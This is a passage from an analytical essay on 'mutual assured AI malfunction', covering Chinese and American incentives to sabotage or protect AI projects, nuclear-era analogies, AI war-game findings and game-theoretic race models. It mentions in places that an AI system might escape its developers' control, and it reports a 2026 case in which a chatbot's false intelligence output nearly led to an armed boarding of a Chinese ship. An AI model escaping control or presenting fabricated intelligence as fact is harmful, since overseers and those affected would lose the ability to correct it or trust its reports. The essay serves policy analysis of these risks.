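Deterrence depends on whether Chinese leaders hold this fear, and they may not. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could be working on other designs when the Americans succeed. Spies can tell Beijing what an American company has built, but not how it will change the balance of power. Beijing could also make the opposite mistake and overestimate an American system. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when miscalculation is more likely.

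Public statements from China describe AI as both a contest and a shared danger. A paper from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, acknowledges that no major power wants to fall behind. It also argues that trouble from AI-assisted hacking, biological research or autonomous weapons can spread across borders, so AI safety belongs on the agenda whenever Chinese and American leaders meet. China's state security minister has warned about American AI, and Xi has called for cooperation on safety.

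None of these statements expresses the fear that Delaney's first claim requires, that an American superintelligence would end China's independence. Officials may still have this fear, as Hendrycks and Khoja assume, but 70% looks high as a description of Chinese thinking in late 2026. Delaney's figure is a forecast, though, and he expects China's awareness to grow as AI becomes more capable. The rapid automation of research at companies like Anthropic could add to that awareness.

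### Reasons to attack and reasons to wait

Delaney lists China's options in order of severity, starting with cyberattacks and sabotage that nobody can trace, such as paying American criminals to cut a data centre's cables. The next options are frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, conventional missile strikes, small nuclear strikes and finally a high-altitude nuclear explosion. He thinks each is much less likely than the one before.

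The case for attacking is that China could not trust the United States. The United States has sometimes tried to replace governments that it saw as threats, and if China waited too long, it could not stop the United States from doing so again. China could not rely on most American promises once nobody could enforce them, but Delaney suggests one that might still hold after the balance of power changed. The United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit, and China would need some way to verify that it had.

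China might also hold off because it hopes to catch up. If progress is fairly slow, or if its spies can keep stealing models well into a recursion, it may never fall far enough behind to need an attack. In the earlier example, an attack made sense for the rival only if E, the expected loss from escalation, was below 60. If China thinks it has an even chance of catching up without an attack, it expects to lose only 50 by waiting, so an attack makes sense only if E is below 30. The hope of catching up can therefore restrain China even if it believes everything Hendrycks says about the dangers of a large gap. Gradual progress towards a recursion also encourages waiting, because there is no obvious day for Beijing to act.

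Current norms also encourage states to wait. Governments treat training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAIM depends on this changing. Views of what is acceptable can change quickly, especially in wartime. Delaney says an attack on American data centres would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

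### How the United States let China build the bomb

In the early 1960s, the United States considered stopping China's nuclear weapons programme by force and decided against it. President Kennedy regarded a nuclear-armed China as a grave danger. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Pentagon a list of options that resembled an escalation ladder, running from diplomatic pressure through sabotage and blockade to air strikes and a nuclear attack. That July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help stop the programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested.

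Officials in Washington then became more willing to accept a Chinese bomb. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a few Chinese weapons would do little to change the balance of power, because the American arsenal was so much larger. An attack would do serious political damage and would probably delay the programme by only a few years. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China carry out a test than attack it unprovoked. They kept the option of striking the nuclear sites if war with China broke out for some other reason, which fits Delaney's remark about Taiwan.

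China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, using enriched uranium. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb because they had misjudged how far China's enrichment had advanced. Air strikes based on their estimates might have left China with enough material for a bomb.

The episode makes a Chinese attack on American AI look less likely. The United States did not attack in 1964, even though it was far stronger than China and China could not strike American territory in return. Today China would be attacking a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. But American officials held back partly because they thought they could deter China even after it had the bomb. Chinese leaders would not have that reason to hold back if they believed that a superintelligence would make the United States impossible to deter.

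The Soviet Union came closer to making an open threat. During its border conflict with China in 1969, it hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. China agreed to border talks that autumn but kept testing nuclear weapons, so the threat seems to have won a concession only on the border.

### Threatening the saboteur

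The United States can also threaten to punish sabotage, and Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem for MAIM's credibility. They think the American threat of a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks, which they trace to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, could apply to sabotage of an AI project. China would have to weigh the risk of American domination against that of nuclear war, and might prefer to risk domination.

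Such a counter-threat doesn't have to be very believable. Suppose China would lose 300 from retaliation, three times what it fears losing to an American superintelligence. With s at 0.6, an attack stops making sense once China thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20%. If China would lose 100 from retaliation, that chance has to be above 60%.

But the counter-threat has the same weakness as the threat it answers. Once China has wrecked a data centre, a nuclear strike would not repair it and could lead China to fire missiles at American cities, so a president might well prefer to rebuild. The United States also has to know whom to punish, and Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make it easier for attackers to imitate someone else.

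A threat to retaliate is most believable against open missile strikes, which China has another reason to avoid. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and might assume it was nuclear. A strong counter-threat would therefore push China towards secret sabotage, which may delay a project by only weeks. China could carry out its threat and still not cause the six-month delay that Delaney's second claim requires.

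Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy along these lines. The United States would commit itself in advance to massive retaliation, protect its projects and hide their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits, and it would leave an American victory possible. The strategy would also reverse nearly everything Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend for keeping the standoff stable.

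### Whether Washington would give way

If China attacked and set American AI back by six months, Delaney thinks the United States would probably back down. World domination is not a priority for the American public, and most people would care much more about avoiding a nuclear war. The United States could achieve most of its aims even if China remained a great power, so both countries would gain from a settlement.

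China could make a settlement easier to accept by limiting its own AI. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead at home, Washington would probably escalate. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would also be willing to restrain itself. That is likely if China fears losing control of AI, but if it fears only American domination, it has strong reason to want its own superintelligence, and Washington would be right to suspect it.

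American officials might also dismiss a real threat from China as empty, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

Domestic politics could make a government more or less likely to yield. Opponents of a deal would call it surrender to blackmail, while Wildeford and Delaney warn that anti-war feeling could push a government into a settlement it ought to refuse. Delaney suggests that a president could present a slowdown as a response to America's own safety worries. This would work best after secret sabotage, when few people knew about the attack, but hardly anyone would believe it after a missile strike on American soil.

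Officials who agreed about the risks might still disagree about whether to yield. Delaney argues that the decision depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without the extra time that yielding would give them, and how a future shared with China compares with one dominated by the United States. An official could welcome Chinese pressure if they thought safety research needed another decade, but would see yielding only as the loss of an American victory if they thought the research was nearly finished.

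Washington may have an option besides yielding or retaliating. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country that could absorb sabotage and keep working would have less need to give in or hit back. If China knew this in advance, it would also have less reason to attack, though it might fear American domination even more.

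### What players do in war games

No state has faced this decision, so researchers have watched people play it out in games. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games, nearly 200 hours of play, held from September 2020 to July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, which usually represented the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. The teams chose their moves at the same time and could keep them secret. A facilitator decided what happened, often with the help of dice.

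In "quite a few" games (the paper gives no exact number), the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. China was more likely to use force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety, which suggests that players acted out of fear of an accident as well as defeat. In a few games, a player used nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers say they have become more concerned about military action by governments that are falling behind.

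States yielded less often than Delaney's 60% might suggest. Races often led to last-minute negotiations, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these usually failed to satisfy both states. States agreed to slow down or build the AI jointly in only a few games, and when the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, at least one usually cheated. Military conflict never improved the ending. It destroyed computing power and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to rush.

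The games also give some reason to doubt that one country will win outright. Often more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, and only a few games ended early because hacking gave a team a decisive advantage. This fits the tabletop exercises in which MIRI's Abecassis saw sabotage slow AI projects without halting them, though one of those exercises was apparently the same game.

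These results depend heavily on who designed and played the game. The three facilitators helped to design Intelligence Rising, decided the outcomes of players' moves and wrote the paper with a colleague. They completed the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk, and none of the in-person games took place in China, so the Chinese government was often played by a few people in Britain guessing what it would do. Gaining power also counted towards winning, which rewarded a desperate attack on the last turn more than real life would.

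RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which a simulated national security adviser led players through an American response. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This is some evidence that the same belief that would drive China to attack also makes Americans less willing to yield, which is the link that lowered Delaney's total to 22%.

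A war game can reveal options that planners overlooked, or show that a plan fails as soon as an opponent responds. It can't show how often real governments would attack. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), League and Dawson point out that players' backgrounds bias the results and that games push people to act when real leaders would often wait. Separating these influences would take more games than even a well-funded team could run with human players. AI players could make that many games practical. League and Dawson tried them in a game between two nuclear-armed countries, but nobody yet knows why such players escalate.

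Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, argues that games built to study combat are poor guides to deterrence, because political decisions depend on different information from military ones. Designers can specify how many missiles hit a data centre, but it is much harder to specify what a frightened leader thinks the other side intends. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation that went wrong over intentions. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

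## Whether mutual threats of sabotage prevent war or provoke it

Misreading a rival's intentions, as the Chinese team did in that simulation, is more dangerous when governments believe they have to attack early. Under MAD, a government that fears a nuclear attack can wait for proof, because it can still retaliate afterwards. But MAIM requires a government to attack before its rival finishes building a superintelligence, and proof may come too late for that.

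### What carries over from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) present MAIM as similar to MAD. To test the comparison, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that they think make MAD work and looked for each in MAIM. They concluded that four are missing and three are uncertain.

| Feature | Under MAD | Under MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | States may own nuclear weapons but not launch them | Missing: AI improves by degrees |
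| Visible attack | States can see missiles coming in time to react | Missing: states may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge their power |
| Clear attribution | The victim knows whom to hit back | Missing: AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Retaliatory forces survive | A first strike cannot destroy them all | Uncertain: nobody knows what an advanced AI attack could disable |
| Retaliation succeeds | The attacker cannot block it | Uncertain: the victim of sabotage can rebuild or move its work |
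| Weapons stay under control | Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | Uncertain: an AI system might escape control |
| Mutual understanding | Each side knows that the other can retaliate | Missing: few governments think in these terms yet |

These differences don't all count against MAIM. The possibility of losing control of an AI system gives rivals another reason to stop the project. Mutual understanding may come with time, as it did with nuclear weapons. The unclear red line and poor visibility are the most worrying differences for the risk of war, because they leave governments guessing about when to attack.

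Wildeford and Delaney mention a nuclear case that is closer to MAIM. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members even to build a bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja use an example of this kind when they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when it was bombed in 2025, whereas China and the United States both have them. The threats against Iran also ended in war, so they are better evidence that states will attack a project they fear than that the threat of attack prevents war.

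### Whether the race itself is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja think it is a mistake to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, which has itself worked even when its assumptions did not fully hold. In their view, MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation, because a rival would sabotage a project as soon as it saw an imminent threat.

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that MAIM could not deter anyone, but it makes war harder to rule out. A government that can retaliate later has time to wait out a false alarm, but MAIM removes that time. A state that can't tell who sabotaged its project may also blame the wrong country. If Russia secretly damaged an American data centre, Washington might well suspect China first. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised it. Two states could then go to war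 because each expected to win.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Rehman and colleagues worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence, while Arnold worries about sudden advances that catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that both dangers are real, and think escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

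MAIM's proponents are right that a frightened government could bomb a data centre without having heard of MAIM. We should therefore compare a race with agreed limits to a race without them, and talks about red lines and escalation should make a race safer. But two of the proponents' other recommendations could add to the danger. They want governments to accept sabotage in self-defence more readily, which would weaken a norm that now restrains attacks in doubtful cases as well as clear ones. They also want projects to stay vulnerable to attack, which makes an attack more tempting because it is more likely to work.

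### The cost of waiting

In the earlier model, the rival attacked only if sL, the loss it could expect to prevent, was greater than E, the expected cost of escalation. That assumed the rival knew what the bidder was doing. Now let b be the probability that a suspicious project really is a bid for dominance, and w the probability that a real bid gets beyond the rival's reach while the rival waits for better evidence. Attacking at once is better than waiting if

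E < bwsL / (1 − b(1 − w)).

If w is zero, the right-hand side is zero too, so the rival should never attack on suspicion. Now suppose b is 50%, with s still 0.6 and L still 100. A state that attacked on this much suspicion would be wrong half the time. If waiting carries a 10% risk of missing the chance, the rival should attack at once only if E is below about 5. The limit rises to 20 if the risk is 50%, and to 30 if waiting is certain to be too late.

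Missile submarines keep w low under MAD. MAIM offers no such protection, because a state that finishes first may be able to stop its rivals from attacking. Mazarr says this gives the faster state a kind of veto over the other's threat. A state that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to hurry, which raises w and gives its rival a reason to attack sooner. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

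False alarms happen under MAD too. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction, partly because a real first strike would have used far more. Soviet ground radar also found nothing. A government that suspects a secret recursion has never seen a real one to compare it with and has no check as simple as radar.

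More openness would help prevent war, but a faster race might not. In the Perry World House collection, Kreps argues that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable, because states would share clearer expectations. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy lead at OpenAI, considers the speed destabilising. He warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. In the model, transparency moves b closer to zero or 100%, while speed raises w. A fast race is safer only if the effect of transparency is larger, but competition usually makes developers more secretive.

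Mazarr also doubts that the threat behind MAIM is credible, because he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This is hard to reconcile with his fear of a hair trigger, since a threat that nobody believes shouldn't make anyone hurry. But disbelief can also be dangerous, because a state might dismiss the threat and continue its project, and its rival might be frightened enough to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

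### When the most alarmed rival decides

MAIM lets any capable rival sabotage another state's project, so one rival's mistake is enough to cause an unwarranted attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three rivals has a 5% chance a year of attacking by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, in a year and about 79% over ten years. But rivals may make the same mistakes, for example because allies share a false report. Depending on how much their mistakes overlap, the yearly chance could be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

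The state that attacks will tend to be the one that most overestimates the danger, even if the others have judged it correctly. Bostrom and two other philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Here too, the least careful actor determines the outcome for everyone, but this actor believes it is preventing a catastrophe.

Having more rivals does make a real bid easier to stop. In the earlier example, a single rival had a 42% chance of stopping the bidder. With three such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. Adding two rivals nearly doubles the chance of stopping a real bid, but it also nearly triples the risk of a mistaken attack.

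Many mistaken attacks would not start a war. A mistaken cyberattack on a training run may delay the victim by a few weeks, while a mistaken missile strike kills people. If one mistaken attack in ten led to war, the risk of war from such attacks would be about 1.5% a year, or 14% over ten years. Keeping early responses mild, as the escalation ladder is meant to do, would reduce the share of mistaken attacks that lead to war.

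The risk also depends on how long the standoff lasts. According to Delaney, supporters of MAIM recommend that the United States and China slowly increase their AI capabilities together under a continuing threat of sabotage. This gives safety researchers more time, but it also gives governments more years in which to make a mistake. Moving to verified agreements after some years, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope will happen, is therefore important to the plan's safety.

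### A false report about a Chinese ship

An incident in 2026 suggests how a mistaken attack could happen. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that a false intelligence report had spread through the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the false report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

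*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

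CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

One source said the episode "almost started a war". In The Intercept, Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, wrote that it could have led to human extinction. Extinction was possible, but the claim is speculative because it depends on how China would have responded to a boarding that never happened. In 1993, the United States wrongly claimed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China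 protested angrily, but no fighting followed. An armed boarding in wartime would have been more dangerous, though a serious diplomatic crisis still seems much more likely than a nuclear war.

The incident shows a military preparing to use force against a feared weapons programme before anyone had properly checked the evidence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching them. The incident did not involve an AI project, however, and it gives no basis for estimating how often states would sabotage one by mistake.

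Suspicions about an AI project would be harder to check than a ship's cargo, because nobody can tell from a damaged data centre whether its chips were running a recursion. Officials also had time to review the intelligence before anyone boarded the ship, and a government that feared a fast recursion might not wait that long. The new US-China channel for AI incidents could help if a worried government used it to ask questions before attacking, though asking would also give a rival that really was attempting a recursion a reason to hurry.

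### Strategies that rely on resilience

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, would reduce the pressure to attack early. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. In that case, the more urgent dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist's pathogen or an AI system that does serious damage on its own, and attacking a rival's data centres would not prevent them.

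Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The plan centers on making the country harder to hurt by dispersing and defending AI sites, protecting infrastructure and preparing people to cope with disruption. Mazarr says this is closer to MAD than MAIM is, because the Cold War stayed peaceful when neither side could gain from striking first. He wants the United States to keep enough ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

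Frelinger and Mueller worry that states will start an all-out race because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their AGI Rideout strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new weapons that rivals build with AI. It is meant to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the race takes, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

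In the model, protecting a project lowers s, because attacks on it are more likely to fail. A rival that makes its own society more resilient lowers L, because it has less to fear from the project. Halving both cuts sL from 60 to 15, so even a modest risk of escalation discourages an attack. But protection can also look like preparation for a bid. If it halves s but frightens the rival so much that L doubles, sL stays at 60, and the rival is as willing to attack as before.

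Resilience therefore works best when both countries invest in it and neither believes the other is preparing a bid. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: protecting them, threatening to punish attackers, and using reassurance or rewards to make restraint more attractive. The promises not to attack that Mazarr discusses are a form of reassurance, although he admits the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

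Both RAND strategies would work less well if recursive self-improvement happened suddenly. Mazarr accepts that leaders might think differently if a single threshold forced them to confront the possibility of defeat. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose fairly quickly during 2026, though gradually enough to watch. Protecting a data centre also doesn't help if the AI inside escapes control, because outsiders would then find it harder to stop. Mazarr's plan includes research on alignment and control, but a rival would have to trust that the developer had done it well.

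### Whether projects should stay exposed

Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain visible and vulnerable, while the RAND researchers want to protect them, however long that takes. Each side can find support in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Its supporters reasoned that both countries would be safer if neither could escape retaliation, because a country able to shield itself might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through the shield.

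Supporters of leaving superintelligence projects exposed to sabotage compare such a project to a missile shield, because it might free its owner from the fear of retaliation. Hardening the project against sabotage, they argue, would therefore be as provocative as building the shield.

However, the treaty did not require either country to expose its retaliatory forces. Submarines stayed hidden, and the United States used its one permitted site to defend missile silos in North Dakota. Supporters of protecting AI projects think the projects are more like those submarines and silos, because a country would need them to keep up with its rival or recover from an attack. A state that knows its projects would survive an attack has less reason to panic.

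The same data centre could serve either purpose, so whether protecting it provokes or reassures rivals depends on how AI develops. Protection is provocative, like a missile shield, if recursive self-improvement could produce a sudden and decisive lead. If progress is gradual and several countries stay near the front, protection is more like putting missiles on submarines, which reassures rivals.

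The treaty's history doesn't settle the matter. The two countries avoided war while it was in force, but added thousands of nuclear warheads. The United States withdrew in 2002. No nuclear war followed, but in 2018 President Putin presented new Russian weapons as an answer to American missile defences.

Governments could take years to settle a dispute under the treaty. In 1983, American satellites discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it violated the treaty. The United States could spend six years arguing about the radar's purpose because one radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A government that suspected a recursion might have only months to settle the dispute.

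Leaving projects exposed to sabotage also has a political drawback. Wildeford and Delaney note that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, and that the United States may not want to give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. Chinese leaders would probably see that ambition as a good reason to keep American projects exposed.

States could compromise by protecting the ordinary computing that hospitals and banks rely on while leaving the largest AI research sites open to sabotage. A mistaken attack would then do less harm to the public, and a real bid for AI dominance would still be vulnerable. But the protected chips could also run AI research, so each country would need inspectors to check that the other was not secretly using them for such a bid.

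## Accidents: whether threats make developers more careful

Inspectors who found no secret bid for dominance could still miss a careless project, because a company can lose control of an AI system it built for ordinary commercial reasons. Nobody chooses to have an accident, so a threat can prevent one only by changing developers' earlier choices, such as how fast to develop AI, how much to test it and whether to start an intelligence recursion.

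Police fine drivers for speeding even if nobody gets hurt, because drivers choose to speed but don't choose to crash. Courts can also punish a driver after a crash, but this wouldn't work for a global catastrophe, because the developer would already be suffering along with everyone else and there might be nobody left to punish it. A useful penalty therefore has to follow the careless act itself, so somebody must be able to see the carelessness.

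Even without a penalty, a developer has a reason to be careful, because it would be among the victims of a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would still accept a risk above 10% rather than fall behind. By contrast, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They place Compton's decision after Germany's defeat, but his memoir dates it to 1942, when the Americans feared that Germany was ahead, and he wrote that even Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity. That makes it a better example of restraint under pressure than they suggest. However, physicists soon calculated that the danger was negligible, so nobody had to give up the bomb.

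### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared catastrophe does nothing to delay deployment. In his model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is aligned and is worth V. The leader then gets most of V and the follower gets a share S, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the AI is misaligned, each state loses D. (The earlier formula for a rival's expected loss called this cost C.) The payoffs are:

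Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Leading is better once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose I is 10, π is 80% and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. Each state wants to deploy first once AGI is worth more than 12.5, whether the loss from a catastrophe would be 100 or 1,000.

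A state with no rival would deploy AGI only if V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which is 37.5 if D is 100 and 262.5 if D is 1,000. Tan calls the range of V between 12.5 and that higher threshold the "suicide region", where each state races even though it expects deployment to leave it worse off. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) shows that if the winner takes everything, the region exists whenever there is any chance of catastrophe.

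Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, which is worthwhile only if V exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Here V is the value of disarming the enemy, I is the cost of attacking, π is the probability that the attack destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, and D is the damage from retaliation. With the same numbers, V* is again 37.5 or 262.5, so a more destructive war does discourage an attack. If well-hidden submarines reduce π to 10%, V* rises to 1,000 even when D is only 100.

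When S is zero, this formula is the same as the one for a state without a rival. The two cases differ only in what happens to a state that waits. In the nuclear standoff it avoids losing D because no war starts, whereas in Tan's race its rival deploys instead, so it faces the same risk of losing D.

A worse catastrophe can speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 75% chance. If the damage from a catastrophe (D) is 100, the state wants to lead once the value of AGI (V) exceeds 6.25 instead of 12.5. If D is 200, it wants to lead however little AGI is worth. Tan therefore expects little restraint after a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, unless governments respond by changing the payoffs.

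According to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing are already in the suicide region. Nobody has measured V, I or D, so that claim is a judgement about what the two governments believe.

### If waiting makes AI safer

The catastrophe cancels out because Tan compares leading and following at the same moment, with the same π. He also assumes that π rises as researchers spend longer on safety, so both states would face a smaller risk if they both waited, but his comparison leaves out that option.

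Suppose AGI is worth 100, the chance of catastrophe is 20% now but would be 10% in two years, and the rival is willing to wait. A state that deploys immediately can expect 70 − 0.2D. If it waits and then has an even chance of leading, it can expect 40 − 0.1D. D no longer cancels, and waiting is better once D exceeds 300. If D is 400, the state can expect to lose 10 by deploying now and to break even by waiting.

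If the state is sure its rival will deploy now, D cancels again. Tan's result therefore applies to a state that expects its rival to deploy regardless of what the state does. He defends this assumption by saying he is describing a race already under way. The assumption may hold in the final weeks of a race, but for years beforehand each government can watch the other and respond.

Tan thinks verification can make developers more careful, because a leader that knows its rival is years behind can take the time to test its AI properly. But he warns that a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system first.

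### When restraint can hold

Abraham and colleagues include the option that Tan leaves out. In their race between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, the first country to get AGI gains A and the other gains B. A country that holds back while the other accelerates has a probability x of being first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c. Mutual restraint is stable if

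c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the shared cost. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, it comes to 24. Once c is above 24, neither country wants to start the race.

If the other country is already accelerating, both will lose c anyway, so accelerating is worth 24 more than holding back, whether c is 30 or 3,000. In that case the model gives the same result as Tan's. Unlike Tan's, it also allows an outcome in which neither country accelerates and both avoid losing c.

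Commercial profits make this restraint harder to sustain. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game in which AGI may take many rounds to arrive and each country earns something in the meantime. If there is a 90% chance in each round that AGI does not arrive, and a country earns 1 more per round by accelerating, restraint is stable only if c exceeds 33, instead of 24.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for restraint. It assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins after pausing for safety has none. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas make racing the only stable outcome if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states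 may both race or both pause, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races.

Pausing unilaterally makes sense in this model because the "pause" is a slower but perfectly safe way of building superintelligence. Against an equally capable rival that is racing, a paused state still has an 18% chance of getting there first. If pausing meant giving up, it could not prevent the rival's accident, and the harm from a catastrophe would cancel out, as it does in Tan's analysis.

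In the model, one state's caution can also give the other a reason to race. Suppose the stronger state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 in the model's units, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it.

| Model | Can a state reduce the risk by holding back? | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
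| Tan | No, because its rival deploys instead | Does not delay deployment |
| Abraham and colleagues | Only if its rival holds back too | Can make mutual restraint stable, but cannot stop a race once the rival is in it |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, even alone, because it may still win safely | Can make a pause worthwhile even against a racing rival |

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger beyond that point is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and if it is high, constant racing is no longer stable. A bigger danger can restrain these firms because each can respond to the other and because there is a speed at which development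 is completely safe, though real developers may not know what that speed is.

### Making haste costly

Developers are likely to go too fast if they bear only part of the risk they create. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates this effect by modeling three competing AI companies as they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the model estimates that this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three were bound by the same rule on how much computing power each may devote to making AI more capable, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%.

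The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The comparison between speed and safety work is more informative. If the companies kept racing but each raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to about 54%. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no speed limit, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

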